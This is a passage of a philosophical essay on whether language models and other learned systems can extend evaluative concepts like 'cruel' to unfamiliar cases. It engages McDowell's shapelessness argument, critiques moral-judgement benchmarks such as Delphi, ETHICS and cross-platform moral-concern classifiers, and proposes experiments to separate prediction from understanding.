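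Queloz doubts that truths about values are connected in this way. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which often conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale. When two beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is mistaken, but someone may have to choose between being truthful and being kind without being mistaken about either, and may rightly regret what she gave up. Queloz quotes a 1978 essay in which Wiggins and Williams wrote that moral philosophy has no deeper level of reality to explore, as physics and chemistry do, and no "secret axiological ordering principle". He concludes that the less systematic evaluative truths are, the harder it will be for a model to go beyond its training data.

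Conflict between values differs from shapelessness. When a teacher raises a failing mark, the act may be kind and also unfair. Each of these judgements could follow a simple pattern, and a learner could apply both words flawlessly, but she could not infer from them whether the teacher should have raised the mark. Conflict between values therefore need not make λ large for "kind" or for "unfair". It matters more for overall verdicts about what to do, and for thick concepts that require weighing competing considerations. "Courageous" is one of these if it depends on what is worth risking a life for.

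A learner also only needs the new verdicts to be related to the old ones in a way it can pick up, which doesn't require the truths in a domain to follow from one another. People who are torn between truthfulness and kindness, for example, may be torn in predictable ways. Queloz accepts that a more sophisticated model could in principle learn to reliably predict which considerations people find relevant, and he claims only that the lack of a system makes progress harder. His argument is more persuasive as a warning about how to prepare the data. If values really do conflict, and researchers remove conflicting moral requirements to make a model consistent, the model will learn a distorted picture of those values.

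### Why a language model is not an outsider

McDowell's outsider has only the insiders' verdicts and non-evaluative descriptions of the cases. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it by insiders. Besides their verdicts, this text includes quarrels, apologies, novels and advice columns in which they explain why something was cruel or defend themselves against the charge. If such a model applied "cruel" to new cases as well as people do, that would not refute McDowell, who never denied that one could learn the word with the help of the insiders' evaluations.

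Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, go much further and claim that a language model has our moral concepts before anyone trains it to behave well. They define a concept as a set of relations through which one experience picks out another. A child comes to understand fairness by connecting the word with norms, effort, reward and what people deserve, and a model's training builds similar connections between words. Their conclusion follows rather easily from this definition. If having a concept is just having the right connections, there is no further question about whether a model has seen the point of fairness or is only tracking how people use the word, which is the question Williams and McDowell cared about.

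*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* more cautiously suggests that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. It says that predicting which new options people would endorse requires knowing their reasons as well as their past choices, and that those reasons usually involve thick concepts. It also holds that these concepts do not reduce to observable features. To judge whether an act was helpful, for instance, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the act furthered it. This is a good objection to relying on a learner that attends only to outward behaviour. But an outsider may be able to record a person's goals, and whether an act furthered them, without evaluating anything. "Helpful" may therefore have a non-evaluative shape that is harder to observe than outward behaviour.

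To test McDowell's third premise, researchers would need to train a system from scratch on non-evaluative descriptions and the insiders' verdicts. Giving neutral descriptions to an existing language model would not be enough, because its training text already included people's opinions about cruelty. It would also be hard to decide which words to remove from the training text. Kirchin thinks there is a large grey area between evaluative and non-evaluative concepts, and suggests that even "similar" and "relevant" may count as evaluative. The choice of what to describe can also reveal an evaluation. A report that a nurse looked at her phone while a patient called for help contains no evaluative word, but its writer had already judged which details mattered.

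If such a system did well on very different cases, that would be strong evidence against premise 3. A failure would be less informative, because the system might have had too few examples or a poor learning method.

If a system correctly predicted the insiders' verdicts on new cases, McDowell might reply that it had come to understand their concern and was no longer an outsider. That could be true, since, as Queloz points out, what engineers train a model to do reveals little about how the model does it. A system trained only to predict verdicts might therefore form some representation of what the insiders care about. But the reply is legitimate only if McDowell can say beforehand what, other than success, would count as understanding, because otherwise no result could count against the premise.

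### What the labels record

In an experiment, a verdict counts as correct if it matches a label that somebody has supplied. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), annotators mark the moral concerns people express in online comments. Its guide says some ambiguity is unavoidable and lets annotators record lower confidence when they have to guess what a writer meant. Such a label is evidence of what the annotator thinks the writer was condemning or praising, but either or both of them may be wrong about what is cruel or unfair.

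Some labels do not come directly from people. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that lists the values bearing on a situation and scores their relevance. It learned from examples that another language model, GPT-4, generated. Kaleido's developers acknowledge that this training brings it closer to predicting what GPT-4 would have mentioned than what people would find relevant.

If the labels are annotators' verdicts, supervenience no longer guarantees that λ can be zero. Supervenience concerns the value of an act, and two annotators can disagree about the same description. Suppose 70% of them call it cruel to forget the guest and 30% do not. Any rule that gives a single answer will conflict with at least 30% of the labels on this case. If the training and test cases contain many like it, λ will be large even if cruelty has a shape. Adding facts about the annotators to the description might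 reduce the error, but the system would then be learning about the annotators as well as cruelty.

Verdicts are still the right thing to measure for part of McDowell's argument, because he asked whether an outsider could predict what insiders will say, and annotators' labels are a sample of that. But the labels are a poor guide to Väyrynen's stronger reading of shapelessness, which concerns what a word correctly applies to. A system that agreed with 95% of annotators might repeat all their mistakes, and one that agreed with fewer might be correctly identifying cases of cruelty that they had overlooked.

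Pock and colleagues seem less worried about this difference. They imagine a model that sees nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, and suggest that we might treat its answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society, rather than immediately as an error. A sociologist could reasonably do this, but someone asking whether the model can extend "wrong" correctly has to be willing to say that the outlook, or the model, is mistaken.

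The choice of cases matters as well as the labels. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) uses situations labelled with a judgement, a rule of thumb and an underlying moral concern such as fairness, and includes only situations that involve a single concern. This makes the labels clearer but leaves out situations like the chocolate case, in which an outsider's list is most likely to fail.

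### Prediction without understanding

Winch's example of someone who knows how probable each Chinese word is but does not understand Chinese now sounds like a description of a language model. Queloz reports that one earlier model continued "the best type of pet is a" with "dog" 59.49% of the time and with "horse" 0.72% of the time. Someone could have a table of such figures without understanding why people rarely keep horses in flats. But no table could contain every sentence a model might have to continue, and Queloz warns against assuming that a word-predicting model relies only on shallow statistics. It may predict better by tracking what would make sense.

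Correct verdicts on new cases are therefore some evidence that a model understands the concept, but they do not establish it. As with a person, the evidence would be stronger if the model could also say what change in the doctor's aims would make the injection cruel, and if irrelevant changes to the case didn't alter its verdict. A model that relied on an unintended cue in the hospital records might match the insiders' verdicts there but fail both of these tests.

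A model that passed would resemble Williams's observer more than McDowell's outsider. It might tell us what Huey, Dewey and Louie would each say about a new show, though it could not share all three outlooks, since they conflict. It might take up each outlook in turn, as Williams's observer does, or work from what it has read about people like them. We could not tell which from the three answers alone. It is also unclear whether a model has anything corresponding to the embarrassment that a human observer draws on when he imagines the scene.

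Queloz thinks that no model, however well it predicts, can judge for a person how important a consideration is to them. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave a difficult cousin off the guest list, and a model correctly predicts that she would consider this cruel. She still has to decide how important that is to her compared with a peaceful wedding. If she resolves always to follow the model's recommendations, she makes a judgement of importance in adopting that policy, and she will have to make others about when and how to act on the advice. This claim is about deciding what to do, and it does not imply that the model would be worse than she is at applying "cruel".

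## What tests of learned systems on new evaluative cases show

Few researchers who test how well models apply words like "cruel" have had McDowell's outsider in mind. Most have measured whether a system predicts people's verdicts. Others have looked at whether it picks out the facts that matter in a situation, or whether it can explain its answer. A system could predict verdicts well and do badly at the other two. Nearly all the systems had learned from text written by insiders, so a good result would not refute McDowell. The tests can still show whether a system depends on surface similarity, and how much worse it does when the cases change.

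### Accuracy on unfamiliar cases

For *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. On examples from this collection that were not in its training set, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was correct 60.2% of the time.

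Delphi could also change its verdict when a few words changed the situation. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Skipping work was okay to visit the hospital but irresponsible to visit a museum. A system that judged sentences by how many words they share would struggle with these cases. However, the researchers chose which examples to publish, and a model trained on so many judgements could learn that people excuse almost anything done "to save a child". A better test would use that phrase where it doesn't excuse the act, such as killing a bear "to save a child a long walk".

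The 92.8% figure measures only how well the system predicted judgments about familiar kinds of cases, because the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples. If one crowd worker wrote about ignoring a call from her boss and another about not answering the phone to his manager, the second case differs from the first mainly in wording. GPT-3's low score is also hard to interpret, because it had not learned how these crowd workers tended to judge.

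Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to teach models morality explicitly, using "moral textbooks" like their collection. The performance of later general-purpose models makes this less convincing. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that in recent studies many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist. But developers do train these models to behave well, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

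The ETHICS benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in the same period, tests thick concepts more directly. In one part, a model classifies whether a trait such as politeness fits a character in a short scenario. In addition to the ordinary test set, the researchers built a hard one by filtering out cases that were easy for models. Language models of the time did much worse on the hard one.

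Selecting cases in this way guarantees part of the drop in accuracy. Suppose a model misjudges 200 of 1,000 cases, and someone builds a hard set from those 200 and 200 that it judged correctly. The model's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, although none of the cases involves a new kind of situation. Similar models will probably do worse on the hard set too. Such a set can expose a model's reliance on misleading cues, but it is a poor guide to how well a model that learned about cruelty from playground cases would judge cases in a hospital.

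Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, made a comparison closer to that example. They used about 35,000 tweets on subjects such as Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo, and about 18,000 Reddit comments on politics and everyday moral life. Annotators had marked which of five moral concerns each post expressed. Skórski and Landowska trained classifiers on posts from one platform, then tested them on other posts from that platform and on posts from the other platform. For comparison, they prompted five general language models from Anthropic and OpenAI to do the same task without training them on the labels.

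The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (P, the share of flagged posts that have the label) and recall (R, the share of posts with the label that the system flags). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a system scores 1 only if it flags every post with the label and no others. "Best prompted" is the highest score any of the five general models achieved with a simple prompt.

| Concern | Reddit test: trained on Reddit | Reddit test: trained on Twitter | Reddit test: best prompted | Twitter test: trained on Twitter | Twitter test: trained on Reddit | Twitter test: best prompted |
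|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 0.808 | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.930 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Authority | 0.590 | 0.495 | 0.460 | 0.742 | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Care | 0.706 | 0.615 | 0.616 | 0.787 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Fairness | 0.643 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.780 | 0.630 | 0.685 |
| Loyalty | 0.542 | 0.392 | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.536 | 0.427 |
| Sanctity | 0.439 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.671 | 0.509 | 0.420 |

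The classifier's score fell in all twelve comparisons when its training posts came from the other platform. A fall in F1 alone might only mean that it had become too cautious or too eager in flagging posts. But it also got worse at ranking them. When the classifier had trained on Twitter, the chance that it rated a random tweet about fairness above a random tweet that was not about fairness was 0.906. After training on Reddit, this chance was 0.770. (The paper also reports false negative rates, but in most of the classifier's rows these do not add up to 1 with recall, as they would if both used the same cut-off.)

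After the move, scores for detecting whether a post expressed any moral concern fell by only about 0.03 on each platform, while scores for particular concerns fell by 0.05 to 0.16. Perhaps people moralise in a similar tone everywhere, but the topics that bring up loyalty or fairness differ between platforms.

In this test, the classifier predicts which concern a post expresses. For example, one post labelled as being about care says that the writer's heart breaks at seeing children separated from their families at the border. The label fits because of the concern expressed, whether or not the separations are in fact cruel. Skórski and Landowska also merged the positive and negative sides of each concern in the Twitter data. The task is therefore closer to recognising the concern behind someone's judgement than to extending "cruel" to a new act.

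The scores may have fallen because two teams of annotators labelled posts differently, rather than because the concerns are hard to recognise in unfamiliar posts. The Reddit annotators had separate labels for equality and proportionality, which Skórski and Landowska combined into fairness, and a post counted as positive if even one annotator marked it. If each team labelled a few hundred of the other's posts, we could see how much of the fall came from disagreement between the teams.

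Skórski and Landowska conclude that training on the task remains better than prompting. Every row of the table supports this when the classifier was trained on the same platform it was tested on. When it was trained on the other platform, the best prompted model beat it in four of the twelve comparisons, and on Reddit the two scored nearly the same except on authority and sanctity. Taking the best of five prompted models favours prompting a little. But the comparison with a classifier trained on the other platform still seems fairer, because the prompted models had not learned these annotators' habits from examples.

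The prompted models mostly failed by missing relevant posts. GPT-4o-mini, for example, found only 12% of the tweets that annotators had labelled as about loyalty. It may have had a poor grasp of loyalty, or it may have required clearer evidence than a single annotator's opinion. Rewriting the prompts raised F1 by at most 0.078. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

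### Finding what matters

Someone who has grasped the point of a concept should ignore changes that make no difference to it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about the models' moral judgements cannot be upheld, because the way the options were presented had biased the answers.

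How serious this is depends on the questions. A person who finds two options almost equally bad might be swayed by which one she read first, even if she understands both. It would be much more worrying if a new label changed a model's verdict on whether it is cruel to kick a dog for fun.

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, May and others proposed ways to tell whether a model is merely imitating moral reasoning. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. This resembles the earlier distinction between tracking a community's verdicts and seeing the point of its concepts. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they start from Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it. A tired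 speaker may make grammatical mistakes in a language she knows well, and similarly, a few bad verdicts would not prove that a model lacks moral competence.

One of their proposals is to test models on cases that are unlikely to appear in the training text. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child would be the genetic half-brother of the man raising him, which sounds like incest. But no relatives have had sex, and if the mother is unrelated to the donor, there is no inbreeding. According to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a news report on the article, the researchers think that a model that rejects the donation solely on the grounds that it is incest is probably matching patterns.

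This case is clever because it separates surface similarity from at least two of the reasons people have for condemning incest. However, people who mainly want family roles to stay distinct might understand the point of the concept and still object to a grandfather who is also the father. A test like this has to specify whose concern the model should follow, as with the earlier question about whether a raped woman was still chaste. The case is also less useful now that people have written about it, since later models may train on the discussion.

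The researchers also propose varying each case systematically, making some changes that matter morally and others that do not. In May's examples, lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable as part of planning a surprise party, but it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A model that relied on wording might react to both changes or to neither. Because the surprise party is a familiar exception, a model could have memorised it, so a tester might instead ask about hiding someone's car keys to keep them at home until the guests arrive.

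In most existing tests, the scenario's writer has already left out nearly everything irrelevant, which makes the relevant features easier to find. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) and found that the vast majority used such scenarios. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had already made the same criticism in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They proposed assessing separately whether a model identifies the relevant features, weighs them, connects them with reasons, reaches a coherent judgement, and detects when it needs more information.

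The largest of these tests of moral sensitivity produced more favorable results for the models than the 2025 study did. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 short moral scenarios and asked them to list every morally relevant feature. They then repeated the scenarios with distractions, either adding irrelevant details or placing the scenario after an unrelated emotional story or a real but unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.

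To compare the lists, the researchers used a separate model that represents the meaning of a text as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. They matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 is the closest match this method can measure. Lists for two unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on average, depending on the model. Lists for the same scenario with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers interpret this as mostly a change in format.

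The comparison with unrelated scenarios is a weak test. Suppose a model lists four features of a version of the chocolate case: the child wants chocolate, the adult has plenty, the adult refuses, and the chocolate would rot the child's teeth. After a distraction, it repeats the first three word for word but omits the fourth. If the closest match for the omitted feature scores 0.6, matching the first list against the second gives an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.90. Matching the second against the first gives 1. Both scores are higher than those in the study, even though the second list omits the fact that made the refusal kind.

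The models could also have separated much of the relevant material from the distractions by looking for moral vocabulary. The researchers used a dictionary of words associated with moral concerns to select the scenarios, preferring those with the strongest scores. They accepted versions with added irrelevant details only if the proportion of moral words went down. They made this shortcut harder by asking for added details that would matter morally in other circumstances, and two experts who checked a sample agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Little's forgotten guest would still be a harder case, because a plain report that someone was not on the list contains no moral vocabulary.

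Kilov and colleagues accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, because a model that answered every scenario with the same remarks about honesty and harm would be perfectly stable. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on scenarios without distractions, and test only whether distractions worsen this performance. The study is therefore good evidence that the eight models kept track of a scenario's general moral content when irrelevant text surrounded it. Showing that the models had grasped the point of a concept would also require changing relevant facts and checking whether the right features appeared or disappeared in their answers.

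### Explanations, and training with reasons

A model's explanation could be better evidence than its verdict, but only if the verdict depends on the explanation. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, cites Snoswell and colleagues for the claim that tests of models' justifications typically use surface-level checks, such as looking for inconsistencies or invented facts, or ask people to rate the justifications. These tests do not establish whether the reasoning supports the decision.

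A tester can check whether a model's stated reason affected its verdict by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. For example, if the stated reason that an injection was not cruel is that the doctor was treating the patient, the tester can change the doctor's aim. If the verdict stays the same, the treatment probably didn't matter. A changed verdict is better evidence that the model grasps what makes an act cruel, although a model trained on many texts about cruel doctors could get this case right through memorization.

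The last ability on the 2025 list, noticing when information is missing, may be harder to fake. Told only that a host forgot to invite someone, a competent speaker would ask whether the guest is usually left out and whether the host cared, but not what colour the invitations were. If a model produced the right questions about many unfamiliar cases, this would show that it could identify which facts could change the verdict before anyone supplied them.

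None of the studies described here shows whether giving a model reasons during training helps it to extend a concept. Delphi was trained on people's judgements, and Skórski and Landowska's classifier on annotators' labels. The tests of moral sensitivity used models that had already been trained. Guarini's training method showed his network which facts made a difference, but not why.

Researchers could run the earlier test with an invented evaluative word on copies of one model rather than people. Because the word is invented, the training text could not already discuss it. Every copy would train on the same cases and verdicts. One would get nothing else, and another would also get a sentence explaining each verdict. A third would instead get a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length, since extra text might help for some other reason. All three would then judge new cases, some similar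 to the training cases and some very different.

If the copy with the explanations did better only on the very different cases, this would support the claim that knowing a concept's point helps a learner apply it to new cases. It would not show that the point had to be evaluative. An explanation such as "because the guest was left alone all evening" may just draw attention to a non-evaluative feature that the other copies overlooked, much as recording treatment improved the learner's rule in the hospital. Researchers could therefore train another copy on explanations that mention only such features, and compare it with a copy whose explanations also say what was bad about them. McDowell's defenders should expect the evaluative explanations to help more on very different cases, while someone who thinks that cruelty has a non-evaluative shape should expect little difference once the features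 are rich enough.

### A comparison with non-evaluative words

These studies also lack a comparison with non-evaluative words, which Väyrynen's objection makes important. He thinks that words in general apply to new cases that a list drawn from past cases would miss, so a drop in accuracy on evaluative words would not show that evaluation caused it. A classifier trained to recognise posts that mention an injury might have lost as much accuracy between Twitter and Reddit as the one for moral concerns did, because people write differently on the two platforms.

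Researchers could check this with the same posts. Annotators would label some non-evaluative properties as well as the moral ones, and researchers would train the same kind of classifier on each label from one platform and test it on another. The labels would have to be about equally common and about equally easy for people to agree on. If annotators agree on 95% of the injuries but only 75% of the cases of unfairness, a classifier may make more errors about unfairness even without a change of platform.

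"Painful" and "dirt" would be better non-evaluative words to test than "horse", which is too weak a comparison for the reasons given earlier. If "cruel" lost much more accuracy in a new setting than either "painful" or "dirt", Väyrynen's general explanation would look inadequate. If all three lost about the same amount and "horse" lost almost none, the result would fit Dancy and Wiggins's view that the difficulty arises with interest-relative concepts in general, although "painful" is an awkward example of one.
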